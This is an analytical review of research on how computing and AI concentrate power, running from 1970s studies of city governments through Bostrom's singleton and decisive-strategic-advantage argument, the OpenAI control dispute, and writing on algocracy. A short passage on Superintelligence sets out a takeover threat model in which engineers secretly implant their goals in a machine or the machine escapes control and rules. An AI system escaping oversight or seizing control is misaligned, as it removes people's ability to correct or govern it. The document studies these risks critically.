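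Computing had nevertheless changed the influence of at least one official in about 80% of the cities. Planners gained influence in about 27% of them, and so did top managers. Mayors gained in 19% and department heads in 18%. Councils gained in 5% and lost in 20%, and they were the only officials who lost more often than they gained. (The paper's closing discussion says that planners gained in "about a third" of the cities, which is higher than its own figure.)

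These totals are weaker evidence for the pluralistic hypothesis than they first appear, because they show that almost everyone gained influence somewhere but not whether they gained it in the same cities. If managers and planners each gained in a quarter of the cities, the totals would be the same whether those were the same cities or different ones. Kraemer and Dutton therefore checked whether gains went together within a city. Where planners used computers a lot, managers and politicians usually did too, but their gains in influence did not go together, so different officials were gaining in different cities.

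### A city manager and a strong mayor

Who gained power from computers depended heavily on the city's form of government. Suppose two cities install the same accounting system. In the first, an elected council hires a professional manager to run the departments. The manager has the computer staff print a monthly list of departments that have overspent, questions the department heads, and takes the figures to the council at budget time. Council members without figures of their own find it hard to argue with the manager.

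In the second city, voters elect a strong mayor, who runs the departments directly. The finance director has the same list printed for the mayor, who uses it to discipline a department or defend an unpopular cut in public. The same program has strengthened an appointed official in one city and an elected one in the other. Under the bureaucratic hypothesis, the finance director would have gained power at the mayor's expense, and under the technocratic one, the analysts who understood the figures best would have gained power in both cities.

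The real cities followed this example. Computing tended to shift influence towards the mayor in strong-mayor cities and towards the manager in council-manager cities. In larger cities, where departments already had more independence, it shifted influence from the top manager towards planners and the operating departments. Kraemer and King (2003), in *Information Technology and Administrative Reform*, add that it strengthened individual commissioners in cities run by a commission. Kraemer and Dutton used the term "reinforcement politics" for this result, in which computers strengthen whoever already controls an organisation. Mowshowitz had expected elite managers to gain, but in these cities that happened mainly where managers were already in charge.

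Reinforcement can also occur when agencies leave a system unused. In the 1970s the federal Department of Health, Education and Welfare promoted shared referral systems, which were meant to pool information about clients and needs among the many agencies serving a large urban area. Supporters hoped that shared computing would bring the consolidation that ordinary administrative reform had failed to achieve. According to Kraemer and King, the local agencies saw no benefit for themselves, and both the systems and the reform failed.

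### Doubts about the result

The study is weakest on the question that most interested Michael and the other early writers. Kraemer and Dutton used planners to represent the technocrats, but a planner who runs a population model is mostly a user of machines that other people maintain. The published ratings do not cover the data-processing staff, who fit the description of a technical elite much better. For evidence about them, Kraemer and Dutton cite Alan Westin's case studies of federal, state and local agencies. Westin did not find "the slightest sign" that information specialists were displacing top and middle managers.

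Computer staff did sometimes control the computers. *Computing and Public Organizations* (Kraemer and Dedrick, 1997), a review of the research, describes a "skill state", identified in later studies of cities, in which the managers of the computing department decide what to computerise and serve their own technical interests. This is a real but limited gain in power, because a computing department might buy a more powerful machine than the city needs and still have no say in where the city builds a school.

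The reinforcement hypothesis can also be made to fit too many results. Planners gained as often as managers did, which looks like evidence that technocrats gained power. Kraemer and Dutton reply that federal grants and reporting requirements had already made planning more important, so computers only added to planners' rise. They may well be right, but they offer this explanation after seeing the result, and someone could have given a similar one for almost any winner. The comparison between forms of government is better evidence, because a city's form of government indicates who should gain before anyone studies the computers' effects.

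Even that comparison depends on the investigators' own ratings. They reconstructed a change over several years from visits at one point in time. They must have known that a city had a strong mayor when they judged whether computing had made the mayor stronger, which could have influenced their judgment. The numbers are also small, since 27% of 42 cities is about eleven.

Investigators saw somebody gain power in 54% of the cities but somebody lose it in only 27%, although under Downs's definition every gain must come at another person's expense. Either some of the gains were better decisions rather than shifts in power, or the losers were people whom nobody rated, such as clerks, junior managers and residents. The researchers acknowledged that they had compared only officials inside the same government and could say little about its power over the public.

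The councils' losses are a concern for accountability, even though the power went to ordinary bureaucrats rather than computer experts. In a council-manager city, the council hires the manager and can dismiss them, so the council is formally in control. If computers help the manager against the council, they reinforce the influence the manager has in practice and weaken the formal authority that voters give the council. Kraemer and Dutton noticed this shift away from elected officials and attributed much of it to the earlier success of reformers who had strengthened professional administrators.

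### From officials to residents

Kling and Kraemer (1981), in *The Political Character of Computing Developments*, considered how computing affected the public. Using data from more than 700 city and county governments, they compared reinforcement with "managerial rationalism", the view that governments use computers to offer residents better services and more choices. Kraemer and Kling (1985), in *The Political Character of Computerization in Service Organizations*, report the figures. They listed 264 applications, each used by at least one local government, and sorted them by whether they supported direct service to the public or internal administration, and by whether they involved much or little control over people. A system for dispatching fire engines helps residents in an emergency, whereas one for processing traffic tickets helps the police and courts catch people who don't pay.

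Services to the public that involved little control made up 19% of the list but only about 12% of the applications that governments ran. Administrative work that involved little control, such as payroll, made up 40% of the list and 51% of what they ran. Kraemer and Kling concluded that governments invested in efficiency and in wider choices for top administrators rather than for residents.

The figures are better evidence that governments neglected new services than that they wanted more control. The largest category was routine paperwork, and cities ran slightly fewer high-control administrative applications than the list would suggest. The list is also a generous baseline, since it includes only applications that some local government had already chosen to run. The 1981 paper acknowledges that citizens had traditionally wanted efficiency, basic services and law enforcement from local government.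 Computers that reinforced these priorities may have suited most voters while making life harder for people on welfare or with unpaid fines.

James Danziger, Dutton, Kling and Kraemer based their book *Computers and politics* (1982) on the same research project, which ran at the University of California, Irvine, from 1973 to 1978. As Agre recounts in *Real-Time Politics* (2002), they called computing a "conservative technology" and proposed that the public should take a wider part in decisions about local government computing. Their proposal follows from their view that power over the computer comes from power over the organisation. If so, teaching more people to program would change little, and reform should instead change who takes part when the city decides what to buy. But the officials who would have to open up these decisions benefit from keeping them closed, so the theory gives little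 reason to expect them to do so.

After the Irvine studies, personal computers reached ordinary desks in local government and were later connected by networks. In 1997, Kraemer and Dedrick still reported reinforcement as the most likely outcome according to the earlier research, but they thought that work by Judith Innes called this into question. Innes had studied environmental impact assessments and federal grants for community development, both of which required agencies to gather data. Agencies seldom used the data directly in decisions, but new participants could use it to draw attention to problems and to argue in terms that the agencies had to accept. In these cases, a legal duty to collect and share information helped outsiders. This is compatible with the Irvine result, because city officials in 1976 mostly kept their computer reports to themselves.

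Kraemer and Dedrick acknowledged that one small group had done much of the research between 1976 and 1986, that some later articles only restated it, and that hardly anyone was doing new empirical work. Several papers that agree about reinforcement may therefore do little more than repeat one finding.

Six years later, Kraemer and King responded to the complaint that the evidence came from the age of mainframes, the large central machines that cities used before personal computers. They said the studies had tracked changes in particular tasks and did not depend on any one kind of machine. They also cited newer work by Jane Fountain, who first assumed that the internet would overwhelm resistance in federal agencies but concluded that even the most innovative uses left the underlying political relationships intact. Her conclusion is somewhat more convincing because it contradicted her starting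 assumption.

### Reinforcement and amplification

Philip Agre, who taught information studies at the University of California, Los Angeles, thought that reinforcement described many outcomes reasonably well but did not explain well how they came about. He proposed an "amplification model", in which people in an institution already have goals, habits and rivals, and use a new technology to pursue the same goals more intensely. The technology changes nothing by itself, but it strengthens existing forces, some more than others. Since many of those forces conflict, the institution may end up very different.

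Elections are one of Agre's examples. Cheaper opinion research lets both candidates aim more precisely at the voters in the middle, which should make elections closer. It also helps a party that controls redistricting draw districts it can hardly lose. Both effects existed before computers amplified them. Agre judged that in elections to the US Congress, the second effect had far outweighed the first, so few districts were seriously competitive.

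The two models often predict the same thing, but they differ over whether making the strong stronger can transform a system. In the reinforcement model, a mayor who gains a little more influence every year is evidence that nothing fundamental has changed. Agre would ask what happens as those gains add up, perhaps until the council can no longer check the mayor. His model therefore handles slow concentration of power better. It is also harder to refute, because after almost any upheaval someone can find a force that was present beforehand. But it does rule out a new elite that owes its rise to the technology alone. In his model, computer experts could gain power only if the institution already gave them something to build on.

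*Will AI Strengthen or Undermine Democracy?* (2025), an essay on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, offers a recent version of the same idea. It argues that AI could help any faction in power exert more control over government, but that organisers and outsiders can use it too. This is closer to Agre's view than to the Irvine group's, since it leaves open which side benefits more.

### When computers replace staff

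Nearly all the systems in these studies only provided information. A city manager who learned from a printout that the parks department had overspent still needed the parks staff to cut the grass and the department head to carry out the new budget. Any of them could delay, leak information or report misleading figures. A system that does the work itself removes the need for their cooperation, and so removes one of the checks on the person in charge.

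The closest evidence, described by Kraemer and Dedrick, is a study by Alain Pinsonneault and Kraemer of how the number of middle managers changed when organisations computerised. Where top managers controlled both the organisation and its computing, they tended to use computers to take over middle managers' work of processing and passing on information. Where control of both was decentralised, middle managers used computers to make themselves more valuable and kept or increased their numbers. Cuts in their numbers usually also required an outside shock, such as a large loss of revenue.

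This supports one half of the Irvine result, because even when computers replaced people, those who controlled the computing decided who was replaced. The other half, that shifts in power are "subtle, limited, and complex", is less likely to apply to an office that has handed its work to a machine. Kraemer and Dutton attributed the small shifts to how little officials used the systems, whereas such an office uses its machine all day.

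Even the first half is open to doubt, for two reasons. City governments cannot go bankrupt and disappear as firms can, so the people who run them have time to adapt a new technology to their own purposes. Kraemer and King also point out that in business, newcomers often changed an industry, as Dell did with personal computers. Established computer makers had the chance to use the same technology to strengthen their position, but they still lost market share. A finding about who wins inside one organisation is therefore weak evidence about whether a new company can take power from older ones, or from a government.

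The second reason is dependence. A city manager in 1976 could dismiss the head of data processing and get by, at worst, with clerks and paper ledgers. If a system has replaced the clerks, and nobody left in the building knows how to do their job, the manager may have to accept whatever the people who maintain the system say is possible. Weizenbaum had already described institutions that dared not change their programs. Where a city is this dependent, the technocratic hypothesis, which did poorly in the 42 cities, would be much more likely to hold, although the power might lie with a supplier's executives rather than its engineers. A city could test its dependence by running the office for a week with the system switched off.

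## Permanent rule by a few: long-term risk writing from 2000 to 2021

The mayors and city managers in the Irvine studies gained a little influence from computers, and they could lose it at the next election or council meeting. From about 2000, some writers considered a more extreme case in which technology gives a few people power that nobody can ever take back. Most of these writers studied catastrophes in general and listed permanent tyranny alongside engineered plagues, nuclear war and runaway machines, usually not near the top.

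*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) brought the idea to a wide audience, although it was not Joy's own. Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, reprinted in his *Wired* essay a passage about machines that do everything better than people. According to the passage, if humans kept control of such machines, "a tiny elite" would control the large systems, as it already did, but it would have a firmer hold on everyone else and would no longer need their work. Joy then disclosed that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's, but he still saw some merit in the reasoning. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) reported that sensationalists, or perhaps Sun's rivals, had pounced on the quotation. Joy's own fear was closer to the opposite,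 that robots and engineered organisms able to copy themselves would let individuals cause destruction that had once required a state. He wanted scientists to give up some lines of research.

### One decision-maker for the world

Another way to restrain dangerous individuals would be a world authority that nobody could defy. In *What is a Singleton?*, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) called this a singleton and defined it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency must be able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy, from inside or outside, and to control major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory.

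A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any person), or even a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Singletons interested Bostrom because all of these forms could solve problems that a world of rivals cannot, such as arms races. The drawback of such a broad term is that someone can predict a singleton without predicting who will rule or whether anyone will be oppressed.

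Bostrom listed, as one benefit of a singleton, protection against a state, elite group or individual that gains a decisive technological lead and uses it to seize enormous resources. He was proposing one concentration of power as a defence against another, much as countries maintain police forces partly to prevent rule by gangs. But citizens of a badly policed country can at least leave, and Bostrom acknowledged that people under a bad singleton would have nowhere to go. At present, other states may overtake or invade a failing one, take in its emigrants, or inspire its reformers, but under a singleton there would be no other states to do this. He thought that surveillance and mind control might make a singleton permanently stable.

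Bostrom believed that a singleton would more likely than not form eventually, but gave no date. He cited as historical evidence the growth of political units from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international organisations. This evidence is selective, because the number of independent states rose greatly during the twentieth century as empires broke up.

Bostrom had described the oppressive version earlier, in *Existential Risks* (2002). He counted any threat that could cause human extinction or destroy humanity's potential as existential, so a tyranny that killed nobody could qualify. His list included a repressive totalitarian global regime. He suggested that a small group controlling the first superintelligence might choose its goals, and that the future might then reflect only the peculiar values of the machine's owners or designers. This is one of the clearest early statements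 of the concern that became prominent after 2022, though Bostrom does not distinguish between owners and designers.

### How a lead becomes permanent

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) explained how a single project could get into that position. The argument has five steps.

1. A project builds an AI system that can do research, including research on AI, about as well as people can.
2. The system helps to improve itself or its successors. Bostrom expected the rate of improvement to equal the effort and skill applied, divided by how hard the system is to improve, which he called its recalcitrance. As the system gets better it supplies more of the effort, so progress may accelerate.
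3. The project moves far beyond human ability before its closest rival has started the same climb.
4. It now has a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning technological and other superiority great enough for complete world domination.
5. It uses this advantage to stop others from catching up, and becomes a singleton.

The third step depends on how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. Bostrom called this transition fast if it took minutes, hours or days, moderate if months or years, and slow if decades or longer. He thought the leader in a technological race is typically a few months to a few years ahead. If the transition takes a week, a rival six months behind will not have started it when the leader finishes, but if it takes twenty years, several projects will be going through it at the same time.

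How much a lead matters depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose, for illustration, that the runner-up is always six months behind. If ability doubles every two years, the leader is only about 19% more capable, but if it doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as capable. The six-month gap could be a commercial nuisance for the runner-up in the first case and could end its independence in the second.

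Even 64 times may not be enough for the fourth step, because a country with a few nuclear weapons can deter a much more advanced one, and spies can shorten a lead. The fifth step is uncertain too, because the United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. Bostrom replied to this objection that the doubts, costs and internal disagreements that hold back a human government might not hold back a machine.

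That reply changes who is expected to rule. Bostrom distinguished two problems of control. A project's sponsor must get the developers to do what the sponsor wants, and the project must then get its machine to do what the project wants. He thought ordinary management could largely deal with the first problem, but the second would require new methods, which he spent much of the book on. The technical elite therefore has its best chance to take power before the machine is finished, when engineers could secretly give it their own goals. After that, the sponsor rules through the machine unless the machine escapes control and rules instead.

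### Why dictatorships ended

Bostrom's argument is mostly about how a group might take power. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why earlier groups had failed to keep power. Caplan used "totalitarian" only for regimes that try to remake human behaviour, and he considered ordinary dictatorships much more durable.

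The main totalitarian regimes did not last long, and Caplan asked whether this was inherent or just luck. He rejected economic failure as the explanation, because Stalin and Mao were most secure while millions starved, and reform came when conditions were comparatively good. Only military defeat removed the Nazis. In the Soviet Union and China the weak point was succession, because the leaders who followed Stalin and Mao were less willing to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

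Caplan thought that the successors softened mainly because freer countries existed alongside their own. Senior officials saw that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and lost faith. A regime could close its borders to keep the next generation loyal, but it would then stop learning from other countries and fall behind until a rival could easily remove it. Under a totalitarian world government, officials would have no freer country to compare with their own, and the government could stagnate for centuries without being overtaken.

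He also argued, unusually, that better surveillance would hardly extend a regime's life, because the post-Stalin Soviet Union had kept people afraid by jailing only a few thousand dissidents a year. He thought the main danger to the regime was a secret sceptic who rose to the top of the party, as he believed Mikhail Gorbachev had. Brain scans might expose such people, genetic testing might exclude them, drugs might make everyone docile, and medicine might keep the dictator alive indefinitely, so that no successor was needed.

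Caplan estimated the chance that a world totalitarian government would emerge within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. He admitted that his numbers involved guesswork.

| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None (his overall estimate) | 5% |
| Cheap, accurate genetic screening for personality, with parents free to decide | 3% |
| The same screening, with extensive government regulation | 10% |
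| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |

These figures do not fit the rest of the chapter very well. If a single world state carries a 25% risk and the overall risk is 5%, the chance of a single world state can be at most 20%. Yet Caplan wrote that over a few centuries world government "seems likely to gradually emerge". If "likely" means a chance of more than half, the overall risk should be at least 12.5%. He could resolve this by saying that many countries may still formally exist under a world government, but he would then need a separate estimate for that case.

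Caplan and Bostrom disagreed about how a world state would come about. In his paper on singletons, Bostrom had suggested that a breakthrough in nanotechnology or AI might put one agency far enough ahead to stop all others from catching up. Caplan replied in a footnote, his chapter's only mention of AI, that modern communications made it highly implausible that the first mover could keep its monopoly for long enough. He expected any world government to begin democratically and decay later. His objection applies to the third and fourth steps of the argument in *Superintelligence*, which appeared six years later. The danger was probably centuries away if Caplan was right about leaks, but it could arrive within months of a breakthrough if Bostrom was right about speed.

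The chapter before Caplan's shows the risk of tying such a forecast to a particular invention. Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder wrote about nanofactories, machines that would assemble products from molecules, including more nanofactories. They considered war and domination by governments with nanofactories the two gravest dangers of the technology. They thought nanofactories were technically plausible before 2020 if a large programme began around 2010. No such programme began, and 2020 passed without a nanofactory. Their reasoning about a sudden lead resembles Bostrom's, so it could be sound for AI even though it was of little use for nanotechnology.

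Caplan feared that exaggerated alarm about other catastrophes would become the excuse for a world government, and that unification might be the greater threat. Many of his fellow contributors would have disliked this conclusion. James Hughes took the other side in *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks* (2008), telling an audience of catastrophe researchers that they had a strong libertarian bias and that anarchy had risks as well as government. Caplan himself wrote on the blog Econlib (2008) that he had never lost a night's sleep over the chapter's scenario.

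### The fight for control of OpenAI

Bostrom's book soon had influential readers. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, recommended it publicly in 2014. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. In 2016 Musk complained of the "one mind to rule the world philosophy" of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, according to Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust*.

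Musk, Altman and others announced OpenAI as a non-profit laboratory in December 2015. In its filings for 2016 and 2017, which Fortune (2026) reviewed, OpenAI said it wanted AI's benefits to be "as widely and evenly distributed as possible". By 2017 the founders had concluded that they needed far more compute than donations would buy. That July Ilya Sutskever, who led the research, estimated that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would ultimately need less than $10 billion in hardware, and urged the others to secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". They agreed to set up a for-profit company, and then argued about who would control it.

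Musk wanted a majority of the shares and the post of chief executive. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control", but that this would change quickly. He proposed a board of twelve, or about sixteen if the board ended up deciding the fate of the world, and put his influence on the larger board at 25%.

Sutskever and another founder, Greg Brockman, nearly accepted. On 20 September they wrote to Musk and Altman that the plan gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They said they shared Musk's fear of an "AGI dictatorship" under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, so it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose. Musk replied within ten minutes that discussions were over, and he resigned as co-chair the following February.

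OpenAI (2024) published the exchange while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, so the selection of emails is hardly neutral. The September email is still good evidence of what the founders thought in 2017. In it, Sutskever and Brockman also challenged Altman, telling him that they did not understand why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him and asking whether AGI was truly his main motivation.

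Sutskever and Brockman also disagreed with Musk about the power of technical staff. He had told them that their greatest power was their ability to leave. They answered that once the company was on track to AGI, the company would be much more important than any individual. The engineers Veblen described could halt industry by walking out, but Sutskever and Brockman expected this kind of leverage to disappear just when it was most needed. They already depended on whoever could pay for the hardware.

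In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It promised to avoid enabling uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power", but the word "unduly" leaves OpenAI to judge whether it has kept that promise. OpenAI also promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. This would ease the pressure to race, but it would also tend to concentrate power by leaving the leading project with one fewer rival. BeInCrypto's *OpenAI Warns Superintelligence Could Concentrate Power Without Decentralization* reported that OpenAI replaced the Charter in April 2026 with five principles, in which it again warned of power gathering in a few companies.

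### A smaller claim about ordinary AI

OpenAI's founders were arguing about a machine that did not exist, but the political scientist Allan Dafoe, also at Oxford, was concerned about existing technology too. In May 2018 he told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, that extreme risks could emerge even if AI technology stopped where it was and people only added data, sensors and computing capacity.

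Three months later Dafoe (2018), in *AI Governance*, set out a research agenda. The extreme challenges he listed included inequality, a world market dominated by a few firms, and stronger totalitarianism. He suggested that advanced lie detection, social manipulation, autonomous weapons and ubiquitous sensors could shift power from the public to elites, especially leaders. His account gives engineers a role only as suppliers of these tools.

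Caplan had thought that dictators already had enough surveillance. Dafoe's list is a partial counterargument, because reliable lie detection would expose party members who secretly doubted the regime. Caplan also did not discuss rulers' need for soldiers who will obey an order to fire on a crowd, a weakness that autonomous weapons address. But the agenda is a set of research questions, with little evidence on how likely any of this was.

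In *The Precipice* (2020), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord included permanent tyranny in a general theory of existential risk. He divided dystopias from which humanity could never recover into three kinds. In one, nobody wants the outcome, but people can't coordinate to change it. In another, most people want it and are mistaken. In the third, which he called "enforced," a small group wants it and imposes it on everyone else. The division is useful because each kind needs a different remedy. Better information might change the minds of a mistaken majority, for example, but it would do little for people whose rulers ignore them.

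Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI that does not share human aims at about one in ten over the next century. He gave no separate estimate for dystopias, and put a mixed group of other human-made risks at about one in fifty. The literature on dystopias was small. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, an undated guide from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, ends with a reading list of four items, including two podcasts, one of them with Caplan, and Dafoe's agenda.

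### When elites no longer need workers

Ben Garfinkel's *Is democracy a fad?* (2021) argued that democracy could decline without the deliberate ruler involved in a singleton, a world government or an enforced dystopia. Garfinkel began with the historical record. States have existed for about five thousand years, and for nearly all of that time dictatorship was the usual form of government. Democracy has been common for only about two hundred years, and trends of that length often reverse.

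He then turned to a theory by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson about why elites accepted democracy. In this theory, elites resist democracy because it means giving up power and living under policies that ordinary people prefer. They resist less when they fear those policies less or fear a revolt more.

Industrialisation changed both calculations. A landowner in a farming society has good reason to fear voters, since they can divide an estate without much harm to the harvest. Dividing a car factory is more likely to cut its output, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. The factory owner also gains something from moderate redistribution, because public schools produce better workers. Refusing reform also became more dangerous. Workers in cities could organise more easily than scattered farmers, armies depended on ordinary conscripts, and unrest could disrupt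 long supply chains.

Garfinkel argued that complete automation would undo most of these changes. Strikes and resistance to conscription would be useless if nobody needed workers or soldiers, and machines might put down protests better than people can. Elites would also have more to lose from elections. Many people might live on welfare while others lived on investments, which would give voters strong reasons to demand radical redistribution. Such redistribution would also be less disruptive than dividing up a factory is today. Schools and public health would no longer make the owners of capital richer. On this view, democracy flourishes in the period between industrialisation and automation.

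The argument resembles the passage that Joy reprinted, in which the masses become superfluous. Garfinkel added an explanation of why elites had conceded power, which makes the claim easier to test. If he is right, ordinary people should lose bargaining power before they lose the vote, and the loss of bargaining power should be greatest where their work matters least.

He acknowledged that the theory can't explain why India is a democracy and China is not, and that it assumes people, rather than AI systems, still hold political power. He also noted that automating only some jobs often raises demand for the remaining ones, which is why wages have grown through two centuries of machinery. He thought automation might even help democracy, because a much richer elite might be more willing to share. Automated vote-counting and law enforcement might also protect democratic institutions from tampering,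 though the same methods could protect a dictatorship.

Garfinkel first gave an 80% chance that, if people still exist and govern themselves in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of them will live in democracies than today. He later lowered it to 65%, calling the figure mostly made up. Readers had pointed out that the historical argument depends on the starting date. People were hunter-gatherers for most of human history and may often have made decisions together, and counting only industrial states also favours democracy. Another reader said that established democracies are fairly resilient, but Garfinkel doubted that this resilience would last for centuries if the conditions that produced those democracies had gone.

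The political scientist Carles Boix was more hopeful about rich countries. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, Boix (2021) expected AI to divide owners and highly skilled workers from everyone else, but thought economic growth and government action might soften the effects. The two forecasts are compatible because Boix considered an economy in which skilled people still earn wages and governments still answer to voters, whereas Garfinkel considered the time after that. In Garfinkel's forecast, even engineers eventually lose their bargaining power unless they also own the machines.

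### Who chose the list of dangers

Bostrom, Dafoe, Ord and Garfinkel all worked at Oxford and knew one another's work. At the end of 2021, Cremer and Kemp, researchers at Bostrom's institute and a sister centre at Cambridge, objected in *Democratising Risk* that too few people with too similar values were defining humanity's risks.

Cremer and Kemp called the dominant school of thought the techno-utopian approach. It measures a catastrophe by the future value lost, so it depends on three contested beliefs: that total welfare is what counts, that people should use technology to transcend human limits, and that the far future matters enormously. In a 2024 reprint, they called it undemocratic for researchers to discuss humanity as a whole while relying on values most people do not share. They added that the approach suits elites who are contributing to the risks.

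This matters for policy whenever safety and freedom conflict. In 2019 Bostrom examined what would be necessary if some future invention let any small group destroy civilisation, which was roughly Joy's fear. One of his answers was preventive policing that could watch nearly everyone. People may disagree about whether this is justified, depending on how much weight they give to trillions of possible descendants and how much to living freely now, and expertise in pandemics or computing does not settle the choice.

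Defenders of the field replied that nobody has to hold these beliefs to want to prevent extinction. Ord had already given other reasons in *The Precipice*, including obligations to past generations who left their work for others to continue. This is a good answer for extinction but a weaker one for permanent tyranny, because people must first decide which societies are bad enough to count, and that depends on the values in dispute. The field was also less uniform than its critics implied, since its handbook ended with Caplan's warning against emergency measures.

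A second possible reply is that researchers who publish arguments govern no one and gain power only if officials or donors act on what they write. But there were few donors. Cremer wrote in an accompanying forum post that the authors had lost collaborators and mentors in disputes over the paper, including over whether it would cost them and their institutions funding. In *Existential security*, Hobson (2023) traced part of the problem to training, noting that the field had engaged relatively little with sociology and critical studies of security.

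As a remedy, Cremer and Kemp proposed recruiting a more diverse field and making its policy recommendations democratically. They left open the hard question of how to do this in practice when future people cannot vote and present voters may care little about them. Still, a panel of citizens could compare permanent tyranny with the other dangers on Ord's list, and people who had lived under a dictatorship might well rank tyranny higher than he did.

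## Data, algorithms and democracy: warnings from 2014 to 2021

From about 2014, lawyers, philosophers and political scientists warned about software that governments and companies were already using to help decide whose taxes to audit, what news to show people and whom the police should watch. Their alarm grew in 2018, when journalists revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy, had obtained the data of tens of millions of Facebook users and used it to profile voters. While researchers at Oxford were estimating the chance of tyranny over centuries, most of these writers thought the harm had begun or was only years away, and they seldom mentioned superintelligence except to set it aside.

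### Decisions that nobody can follow

The Irish legal philosopher John Danaher took up a complaint by the technology critic Evgeny Morozov, who wrote in 2013 that data systems were surrounding people with "invisible barbed wire". People feel free, but algorithms guide them for reasons they cannot see. In a blog post of January 2014, which the IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, also published, Danaher turned the complaint into a formal argument about algocracy, or rule by algorithm. The danger he described is that computer systems make public decisions, or narrowly constrain them, in ways that citizens cannot follow or contest. Two years later Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, gave the argument this form:

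1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algocratic systems limits how far people can do either.
3. Reliance on such systems is therefore a threat to legitimate decision-making.

In 2014 he had also claimed that algorithms undermine freedom and prevent participation altogether. Even then he saw a difficulty with the claim about freedom, since people who track their own habits often gain control over their lives. In the 2016 version he drops that claim and argues only that algorithms limit participation, which is easier to defend. A later chapter, *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, acknowledges that government by algorithm can free people as well as enslave them.

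Danaher modelled the argument on the philosopher David Estlund's worry about epistocracy, rule by those who know best. If good results make a government legitimate, and some people are better at achieving them, it seems to follow that those people should rule. The usual reply is that legitimacy also requires that citizens be able to take part and understand. Danaher pointed out that officials may favour an algorithm for the same reason they favour an expert, and that the algorithm may be even harder to understand.

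His main illustration is an Amazon warehouse. In a traditional stockroom, books are shelved with other books, so a worker can learn where things are. Amazon instead gave every item a barcode and let a program assign it to any shelf with space. The company wasted less and turned over its stock faster, but very different goods ended up side by side, and no worker could find anything without the program's directions. The workers know what the system is for, but they can't check it. Danaher feared that public administration would change in the same way, through a series of sensible improvements.

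He thought a state that can punish people owes them, as moral equals, a chance to examine the factors behind its decisions, so publishing a system's general purpose would not satisfy him. He saw three obstacles to this scrutiny. Companies and agencies keep programs secret, to protect their profits or to stop people from gaming the rules. Machine learning produces rules that programmers often cannot explain. A new program also usually works with many older ones written by different teams, so hardly anyone understands the whole system.

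Danaher also considered whether the real rulers are the people who design the systems. Politicians might set an aim, such as less crime, and leave programmers to pursue it with their superior knowledge. He answered that even the programmers would eventually be unable to understand some systems, much as Weizenbaum had said of large programs in 1976. If the programmers did understand them, citizens would merely be ruled by experts instead of algorithms.

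This second answer also made him pessimistic about remedies. European law already gave people a right to avoid important decisions made by a machine alone, but a judge reviewing such a decision would have to rely on technical experts. Personal AI assistants might help citizens understand the state's algorithms, but most people would depend on others to build the assistants. Danaher did not want to scrap the systems either. A program that searches financial records can find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss.

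His first premise is stronger than his own view of legitimacy supports. He held that good results and fair procedures both count, and that a society may have to trade some of one for some of the other. On that view, understanding can be weighed against other benefits rather than treated as an absolute condition. His argument still shows that opaque systems have a drawback, which is easy to overlook when the benefits arrive first.

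How much is lost depends on what citizens need to understand. Danaher wanted them to know more than a system's general purpose but less than every detail, which leaves a wide range. In the Dutch childcare benefit scandal, parents could have done a great deal if they had known only that nationality affected their scores, and secrecy alone kept that from them.

### Steering people's choices

People affected by an opaque decision at least know that somebody else made it, but they may have more trouble noticing influence over choices that feel like their own. Nine European scholars from several fields first warned of this in German in 2015. Their warning reached a wider public in Scientific American as *Will Democracy Survive Big Data and Artificial Intelligence?* (Helbing, Frey and colleagues, 2017).

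A nudge is a change in how a choice is presented, meant to steer people without forbidding anything. Helbing and his eight co-authors called the combination of nudges with personal data "big nudging". A platform uses each person's searches, purchases and movements to infer what is likely to persuade them, then adjusts its suggestions to fit. A government with access to such a system could push undecided voters towards itself, and outsiders would struggle to detect this. Helbing and his co-authors warned of a "Feudalism 2.0" in which a few decision-makers controlled the algorithms. They thought it would hardly matter whether these people worked for the state or for companies.

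They claimed that whoever controls this technology can win elections, but also that attempts to control opinion are bound to fail because society is too complex. These claims are more compatible than they first appear. A small change in votes can decide a close election, since moving one voter in a hundred from one side to the other changes the margin by two percentage points, whereas governing by nudges requires knowing the later effects of each nudge. During the swine flu epidemic of 2009, for example, German officials encouraged everyone to get vaccinated, and some who did developed narcolepsy. But the claim about elections still needs evidence that a platform can change the vote of one person in a hundred, and the scholars relied mostly on its plausibility.

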